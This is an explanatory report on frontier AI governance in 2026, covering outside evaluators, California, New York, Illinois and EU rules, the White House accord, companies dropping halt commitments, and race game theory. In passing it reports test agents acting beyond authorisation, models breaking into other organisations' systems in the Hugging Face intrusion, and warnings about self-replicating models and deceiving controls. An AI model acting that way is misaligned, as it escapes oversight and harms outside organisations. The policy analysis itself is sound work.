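Companies object that evaluators would learn their trade secrets. The information that shows how risky a model is can also be what rivals most want, and CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's agreement with METR at least partly solves this problem. Anthropic can remove a few defined kinds of information, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a removal without revealing what was removed. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators could not reveal the redactions without permission, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

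The security objection is stronger, because every person with access is another route for theft, and the tests themselves can go wrong. In one exercise, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs, and agents behaved in ways it had not authorised. AISI has since tightened its security and acknowledges that work remains. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved an outside company's misconfigured test environment. These accidents are a reason to have evaluators work at the AI company, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, under escort and on the company's own devices. This protects the weights better than giving several outside organisations access from their own systems.

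The evaluators' dependence on the companies is harder to remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, and can presumably choose not to invite them back. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet its first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company it already runs a joint business group with, and Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Goodfire's independence is also open to question because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly refused, which suggests that it values its independence.

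Even non-profits with their own funding need companies to give them access, and few organisations have the skills to use it. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo has tested models for Meta and OpenAI. Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work at Anthropic, helped Meta build its tests of chemical and biological attacks. An evaluator that published a damaging report about one company might worry that another would not invite it. It would have less reason to worry if someone other than the company chose the evaluator, or if companies had to give a public reason for ending an arrangement.

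Some critics doubt that so few people can do the job. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that those inspectors work in whole teams and draw on decades of established practice.

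A small team of reviewers can learn a good deal if it chooses which decisions to inspect. Suppose a company makes 200 safety decisions in a year and breaks its own rules in ten of them. Reviewers who examine 20 at random have about a 66% chance of finding at least one violation, but they may find none if the company picks the 20. If the company's only violation is continuing to train a critical model, a random sample of 20 has just a 10% chance of including that decision. The team would do better to examine every decision about a critical model and sample the rest.

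## What the law requires and who can order a halt

An outside reviewer can report that a company has ignored its own framework, but only someone with legal authority can make the company stop. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. None of these measures clearly lets an official stop a training run, and only the EU is known to have the power to keep a finished model off the market.

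| Regime | Must the company publish a framework? | Must it follow the framework? | Does anyone outside check? | Can an authority stop development or release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Companies that sign the Code give the full text to the AI Office and publish a summary where necessary | Yes, if they sign; others must meet the Act's duties in another way | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models; outside evaluators get access after release | Release in the EU, yes; development, disputed |
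| California, SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Yes | Yes | No audit; the company reports how far it involved outside evaluators | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Yes | Yes, on California's model | No recurring audit | No such power known |
| Illinois, SB 315 (mostly from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Yes | Yes | Independent audit every year | No such power known |
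| White House accord (29 September 2026) | No | Does not apply | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires | No |

### California's law and the two built on it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the company's thresholds, mitigations and use of outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

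Because a company must "comply with" its framework, a voluntary promise in it becomes a legal duty. If a company promised to stop developing a critical-risk model and then carried on, California's Attorney General could sue. But the law does not require companies to make that promise or to say when they would stop training. A framework "may include" several tiers of risk, and it must explain how the company reviews its mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house.

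A company may also weaken its framework at any time, without official approval or a waiting period. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company that expected to reach its critical tier could remove its commitment to halt, publish the new version the same day, and continue training without violating either version.

Meta changed "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" three months after the law took effect. The change was surely material, so Meta had until 7 May 2026 to publish a justification. Meta gave no reason in its change log for removing "Stop". It could reply that the law requires it to justify the revision as a whole, and that the revision is justified because it covers more dangers. The law doesn't specify whether each change needs its own justification. Anthropic, by contrast, gave its reasons when it dropped its pause commitment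 in February.

The duty to comply may discourage clear promises, because the law penalises companies for breaking their promises but permits vague ones. A court could easily tell whether a company had broken a promise to stop development, but would struggle to decide whether risks had stayed "within acceptable levels". Anthropic and Meta both withdrew clear commitments within about three months of the law taking effect, though the timing does not show that the law caused either decision.

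Vague wording in OpenAI's framework has already complicated one complaint. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required for models at the high cyber tier. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A case against Meta could face the same difficulty, because its framework gives two inconsistent conditions for continuing work on a critical model. No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December.

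Even a successful case would cost a large developer little. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.1% of the loss from a halt that costs the company $1 billion. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a draft that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. Bad publicity or a customer's lawsuit might worry a company more than the fine.

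SB 53 may do more to expose a broken halt than to punish one. It bars a company from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, so secretly training a model after announcing a halt would be a separate violation. The law protects employees who report violations if their job includes managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on the training run might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They may withhold a report from an officer it accuses, but the law does not require them to. This could matter at Meta, where complaints about a model's tier go to the two people who assigned it.

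Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, but most categories in the definition require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The Hugging Face intrusion, one of the year's most serious AI incidents, caused none of these. It would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it was not required to report the intrusion.

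Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concerned outside checks. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Neither bill, as introduced, would have let an official halt a model.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the amended act shares its core template with California's law, which contains no such ban. New York requires faster incident reports than California. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the deadline as 72 hours in both New York and Illinois.

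Illinois added the audit requirement that California had dropped. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are following their frameworks. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out (DLA Piper, 2026). At Meta, an auditor could therefore ask whether the Director of Alignment and Risk is able to resist the Chief AI Officer.

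In Illinois, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The developer publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency, so the state may not see everything the auditor found. Fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations, and only the Attorney General can bring a case. The audit should make it harder for a company to ignore its framework unnoticed, but a company with a weak framework could still pass.

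### The European rule on proceeding

The EU's AI Act goes further because its requirements do not depend entirely on a company's own promises. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Companies can show that they are meeting these duties by following a voluntary code, the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety chapter contains a conditional halt. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, signatories must add mitigations, repeat the assessment and, where necessary, withhold or recall the model before proceeding.

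The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as under Meta's current framework, but the Code constrains those criteria. For the main categories of risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must justify the tiers and leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model's abilities or its safeguards fail. Meta's undefined "acceptable levels" would probably not meet these requirements.

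Signatories may weaken their frameworks, but they must explain how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. The framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art". This requirement could stop one company from falling far behind the others, but it would be less useful if all the leading companies removed halts from their frameworks, since they could then argue that the state of the art no longer included them.

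Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Unless Meta has since signed, Measure 4.2 does not bind it, and it must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

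A company can sign without complying, but the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion. A fine that large could change a company's decision about a halt, but California's fines probably could not.

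The Commission can restrict a model's supply in the EU, but it cannot shut down data centres abroad. A developer could therefore withdraw the model from Europe, keep selling it elsewhere and continue training its successor in the United States. The threat of a restriction could still influence development, because losing the European market would be expensive.

It also has few people to do the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the Code had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100.

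### The first European inquiries

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

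Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, repeated this account but could not independently verify it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has confirmed that the office sent requests on these subjects but did not name the companies in her speech.

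Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

If the official is right, the Commission can act once a test has gone wrong, but may have no power over a dangerous model that is still safely contained, which is when a development halt would be most useful. The Code's promise covers development, and a signatory that broke it would have trouble claiming to follow the Code. It is unclear whether the Commission could penalise the company for that alone. California's law covers this stage more directly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule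 they set, developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the state can only read these summaries.

The Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction by mid-October, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. No later finding or fine against either company was publicly known by early December.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), President Trump ordered a voluntary system in June 2026 for officials to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September, he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI.

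The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord does not require a critical tier or a halt. It also does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company could commission a much more thorough review than another.

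The administration met the companies again on 3 December and announced deadlines. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

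From what is publicly known, Meta has the most to do, because it has announced no embedded evaluators and its board has no stated role in decisions about tiers. A committee that insisted on fixing problems could in practice delay a model, including during training. The accord would then have given Meta something like the independent check its framework lacks. But the directors would be using authority they already have over the company's managers, and the accord does not oblige them to use it.

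### When a tester disagrees with the company

Suppose a company rates a new model's cyber risk as high and prepares to release the model. An outside group that tested it concludes that the risk is critical. Under its framework, a critical rating would require the company to stop development until better safeguards are ready.

Under the accord, the tester's report would go to the board committee if the tester was also the company's chosen evaluator. The committee could side with the tester, ask for more tests or accept the company's rating. If the committee did nothing, the accord would give the government no remedy.

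In California, the company could release the model on schedule, but it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. If the tester's work formed part of those assessments, the summary would have to include its results, and hiding the disagreement might be misleading. An honest difference of opinion is not a violation, so to win a case over the rating, the Attorney General would have to show that the company had departed from its framework, for example by skipping a required test. This would be very difficult if the framework left the final judgement to the company's executives. New York's law would probably produce the same result.

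In Illinois, an auditor would later examine how the company reached its rating. If the framework required executives to consider outside findings, the auditor could report a failure to comply if they had ignored them, but the company might pass if they had read the findings and rejected them. An annual audit could take place many months after the release, when the company might already have replaced the model.

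The tester would have the best chance in Europe. A company that had signed the Code would have to allow for its own tests having understated the model's ability, and the outside result would be direct evidence that they had. If the company still refused to change the rating, the tester could alert the AI Office, which has channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The office could demand the test records and, if they were insufficient, evaluate the model itself. The Commission could then restrict or withdraw the model in the EU, even if the company still rated it high rather than critical.

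But the model might be on sale for months before the office finished its inquiry. If the company had not yet released the model, the exemption for research and testing could delay or prevent the inquiry, and training could continue.

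## Whether a company keeps the commitment while rivals continue

No law clearly lets an official stop a training run, so a development halt lasts only as long as the company wants it to. A promise to halt is a credible commitment if the company still has reason to keep it when doing so harms its business. The pauses of 2026 were a weak test of such promises because most training resumed within weeks. During an indefinite halt, a company would lose customers, staff and investors to rivals whose models kept improving.

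A company that has promised to halt development will look for the cheapest option if its rivals continue. Suppose that halting would cost $1 billion, secretly breaking the promise would cost $3 billion in fines, lawsuits and lost trust, and rewriting the promise would cost $100 million in bad publicity. The $3 billion penalty would not make the company halt, because it could rewrite the promise instead. Heavier penalties for breaking a promise do little good while companies can withdraw it cheaply.

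Companies can currently withdraw the commitment easily. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company can publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026. At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updating the framework and reports to the executive in charge of building the models.

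The usual reply is that frameworks have to change as knowledge grows. Anthropic's first policy required strict safeguards for models that could survive and copy themselves without help. In October 2024 the company decided that these abilities, as it had specified them, did not justify those safeguards, and made them a trigger for further testing instead. If it had been unable to change the rule, it might have spent its effort on the wrong danger. Williams and Freund also think that current frameworks will become inadequate and that the industry should not settle on one approach too early.

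A company could keep this flexibility and still make its promise more credible if it tightened rules immediately but waited six months before loosening them, or kept any model already in training under the old rule. It would then have to follow the old rule for the model that made the rule inconvenient. Neither Anthropic nor Meta has announced such a delay.

### Learning or retreat

Without such a delay, outsiders have to judge each revision after the fact. Three signs can help:

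- **Timing.** A company that has learned something about a danger has reason to change its rule whether or not one of its models is about to meet the threshold.
- **Published reasons.** A good reason points to evidence that others can dispute.
- **Stricter parts.** New knowledge seldom shows that every rule was too strict, so a revision that only loosens deserves more suspicion.

The signs can conflict. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders. The standard is part of its safeguards for models that could help make biological weapons, and Anthropic began applying those safeguards to models the same month. Its change log lists nothing stricter in that update, but Anthropic did give a specific reason there. It said the biological danger comes mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and few employees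 could steal a model. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic might have found it less persuasive a year earlier.

Meta's 2026 revision is mixed too. Meta did not need the change to release Muse Spark, although the timing looks bad because the revision appeared the day before Meta announced the model. Meta had rated Muse Spark high, not critical, and the old rule allowed release once mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. Parts of the new version are stricter, since it covers loss of control and brings more models into the upper tiers.

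The stricter parts mostly determine which models Meta examines, while the looser part determines what Meta gives up when it finds a dangerous one. If Meta removed "Stop" because a halt would also have prevented repairs, it could have said so and written an exception for them. On the public evidence, Meta seems to have widened the scope because of what it learned, but removing the halt looks like a retreat from its commitment.

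### Anthropic gives up its pause

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment six weeks before Meta dropped "Stop". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the safety-level system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version of the policy, from October 2024, extended the exception to any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

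Many people read the policy as binding. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up and ignore any order to release him, whereas Anthropic could always release itself from its commitment. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited him to hold the company to it. Williams and Freund also fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression.

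Under the old policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Under Version 3.0, it starts with the safeguards it already has and promises to delay for stronger ones only if it has a clear lead or its rivals also have strong safeguards. Anthropic previously required security good enough to stop thieves working for a state for more capable models, but now recommends it to the industry instead.

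Besides the risk of falling behind, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, so Anthropic had only a weak case for asking others to act. Anthropic also said that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that it expected to need some safeguards no company could put in place alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

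The last reason explains why Anthropic expected to miss its own standard, but a pause rule is meant for exactly that situation, since it requires a company to stop if it cannot build the safeguards. Anthropic's real objection in 2026 was to stopping while others continued, a problem for which it had already written an exception in 2023.

Still, Anthropic does better than Meta on the three signs. It changed the policy before reaching the levels where the pause was most likely to apply, and it explained the change at length. It also added duties, including to issue regular risk reports that cover some internal models and to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a rival adopted at similar cost.

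Critics were mainly concerned with trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote in a comment quoted in the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Another reader reasonably asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand. Mowshowitz pointed out that Karnofsky, who argued for the change, had not been at Anthropic when it made the promises. At any company, the people who have to bear the consequences of a halt may not be the ones who promised it, and may feel less bound by the promise.

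Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Meta's change followed within weeks, though Meta did add new reports. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's revision caused Meta's change, but it must have made the change easier to defend.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI stated in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the statement drew criticism.

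The framework is broader than the announcement, because a rival could trigger the clause by developing such a system, even without releasing it. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its safeguards only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and it publicly acknowledges the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

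OpenAI would violate its framework if it weakened its safeguards without publicly acknowledging the change. The other conditions are weaker than they look. The more dangerous a rival's model is, the less OpenAI's own model adds to the overall risk, so OpenAI has the most room to weaken its safeguards when a competitor behaves worst. If the rival blocked 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own rate from 90% to 25% and still be more protective than the rival.

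The clause does not mention halts, but it could shorten one. OpenAI's halt for a critical model ends when the company has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard, which could happen sooner if a rival's conduct allowed OpenAI to lower that standard.

As far as outsiders can tell, the clause still stands. When OpenAI rated Astra critical on 1 September 2026, its announcement linked to the April 2025 update as the framework in force. Four weeks later, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. As of early December, there was no public sign that it had replaced the April 2025 framework or used the clause.

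### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this kind of pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Because safety takes time, a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

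A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as:

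*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, or *s* ≤ *d* ÷ *e*

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Halving the enmity instead has the same effect.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, better information about who is ahead can also increase it, because a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a new reason to cut back on safety.

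The model has one race, one winner and no way to make an agreement. But AI companies release new AI systems every few months and can watch what the others do, so a company could halt on condition that its rivals halt too.

### When each company would halt if the other did

The table gives invented payoffs for two companies, where a higher number is better.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
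| **A halts** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A continues** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by halting if B halts (4 rather than 3) and by continuing if B continues (2 rather than 0). The same is true for B. Both do best if both halt, but once both are continuing, neither gains by halting alone.

A's choice therefore depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B halting. Halting is worth 4*p* to A and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so halting is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two companies that both wanted to halt could continue indefinitely because each thought the other was only 50% likely to halt.

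Reliable checks would make a large difference. Suppose outsiders have an 80% chance of exposing a broken halt early enough for the other company to resume without losing ground. If they do, each company gets 2. Halting while the other cheats is then worth 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, instead of 0. Cheating while the other halts is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3, or 2.2, instead of 3. A would now halt if it thought B was more than about 18% likely to halt.

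A company might value continuing alone more than this. If continuing alone were worth 5, each company would continue whatever the other did, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Trust would not help, since A would continue even if it were sure B would stop. But the same checks would reduce the value of continuing alone to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5, or 2.6, which is less than the 4 from a joint halt. Verification could therefore make a halt possible even between companies that would each otherwise continue if the other stopped, though the methods for checking a training halt are still far from this reliable.

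A large lead also reduces what a company loses by halting alone. If A is six months ahead and needs two months to repair its safeguards, it can stop and still be four months ahead when it resumes. That might be worth 3 to A, more than the 2 it gets if both continue, so A would halt whatever B did. This works only if the lead is longer than the halt. A lead can be long enough for a repair like OpenAI's in September, which took less than two weeks, but may not be long enough for a search for safeguards that nobody knows how to build.

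Anthropic's version 3.0 contains two promises that follow this reasoning, both limited to models that could do something like compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

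Anthropic promises no delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, because it then has neither a clear lead nor careful rivals. This is also when a company loses the most by halting and when the race model predicts the most danger.

### The dispute over pacing

In the autumn of 2026, the industry publicly debated whether to slow down together. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" supported this, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* of 12 September. Amodei proposed first placing outside evaluators inside companies, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating internationally. This order makes sense given the payoffs above, because a company has more reason to slow down once it can check on the others.

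The main safety argument for a slowdown is that companies could lose control of their models before they know how to contain them. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, cites a 12 October post in which Anthropic suggested that models might begin to replicate themselves "within months". Anthropic thought this most likely on internet-connected devices such as ovens and televisions, which nobody can switch off centrally.

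Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown in September and again in October, when Meta released Muse Wonder. He argued that lawsuits and lost users already give each company reason to be careful, and cited Meta's delay of its Muse agent as evidence that a company can slow down without an agreement. His argument is reasonable for short delays over faults that users would notice, but the Muse agent delay does not show that a company would accept a long halt.

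Each side has something to gain from its position. Forlini reports that Meta plans to spend $145 billion on computing in 2026, about twice its 2025 spending, and has to justify it to investors. Meta had also only recently caught up with the leaders, so a slowdown agreed a few months earlier might have kept it behind. By the same reasoning, a slowdown would have protected Anthropic and OpenAI's lead.

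Forlini also describes the argument that a slowdown is only as strong as its weakest link, so Meta's refusal alone could defeat it. This argument fits deliberate attacks better than accidents. Someone who wants help with an attack will choose the least protected model available, so one careless company can undo much of what the others achieve. With accidents, each company adds to the total risk. If five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe during training, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%. If four stop and the fifth refuses, it falls to 2%. If only one stops, it falls to about 7.8%, but that benefit disappears if the other four respond by taking more risk and the chance at each rises to 2.5%.

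On 30 November, OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position by proposing common limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Amodei had presented his own proposals for legislation on the pace of development a few hours earlier. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for shared standards. According to InfoCom, the company said it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. This uncertainty keeps both companies in the table from halting.

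OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and has published its own models' scores. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its scores with internal code, so outsiders can't confirm them. If *Racing to the Precipice* is right about the effects of information, publishing scores could make matters worse, because companies would learn how close their rivals are but not whether anyone has stopped. The scores would be more useful as part of an agreement that outsiders could check.

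Both companies have slowed down without an agreement. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. The delay is better evidence of restraint than an essay or a proposal because Anthropic lost time while rivals were free to continue, but it was much shorter than an indefinite halt would be.

### Handing over the lead

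The strongest reason for a careful company not to halt is that a less careful one may take its place. This was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause commitment. The company added that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

Suppose a careful company's model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 10% chance. If only the first model to arrive matters, and the careful company has an even chance of being first, the overall risk is 7.5% if it competes and 10% if it halts, so on these assumptions it should continue.

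But the answer changes if both companies finish their models and either model could cause the catastrophe. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%, compared with 10% if the careful company halts. Continuing would be justified only if the careful company's presence cut the rival's risk from 10% to about 5%.

The second case seems closer to the industry of 2026, where several companies reach similar abilities within months of one another. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the first powerful AI determines the outcome, which may be true of some later model. A company relying on this assumption should say why it expects to be first and how being first would stop the others.

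A careful company can make its rivals safer. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies have since added filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. A company with an outdated model and falling revenue would probably have less of this influence. But the framework that others imitated included the promise to pause, and a company that continues development also pushes its competitors to keep up. Forlini writes that the success of Meta's Muse assistant in September compelled OpenAI to unveil a rival product.

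Any company can also make this argument because, as Campos pointed out, every company considers itself more responsible than its rivals. If they all continue for that reason, most of them must be wrong, and none will find out from its own assessment. The argument deserves more weight from a company that lets outsiders compare its safeguards with its competitors' and says how large a risk would make it stop even if its rivals continued.

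### How far one company's halt reaches

A company that keeps its promise can stop only its own models. OpenAI began releasing Astra, its first model in the critical tier for cyber risk, on 3 September. By 13 October, the testing company Vals had ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks, according to Forlini. The ranking does not show that Muse Wonder has critical abilities, and it may partly reflect how often each model refuses such tasks. But it suggests that if OpenAI had withheld Astra, customers would have waited only weeks for another leading cyber model.

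Open-weight models further limit what a halt can achieve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the most capable models by a few months. Once a dangerous model's weights are public, a later halt cannot undo the release. The lag can also be smaller in a particular field than it is overall. In Meta's own tests on biological threats, for example, one open-weight model had already outscored Muse Spark.

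A halt by one frontier company hardly delays open-weight developers if they reach an ability independently. But if they learn partly from released models, for instance by training on those models' answers, holding back a release slows them down too. A training halt would deny them the same material if it meant the model was never released.

A halt may gain only a few months, but software companies can use that time to repair flaws the withheld model has found, and the repairs still work after a similar model becomes public. A few months would help much less against a new biological agent, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. A company that halts over a biological risk therefore depends more on other developers stopping too, including open-weight developers such as Z.ai, which still had no safety framework in June.
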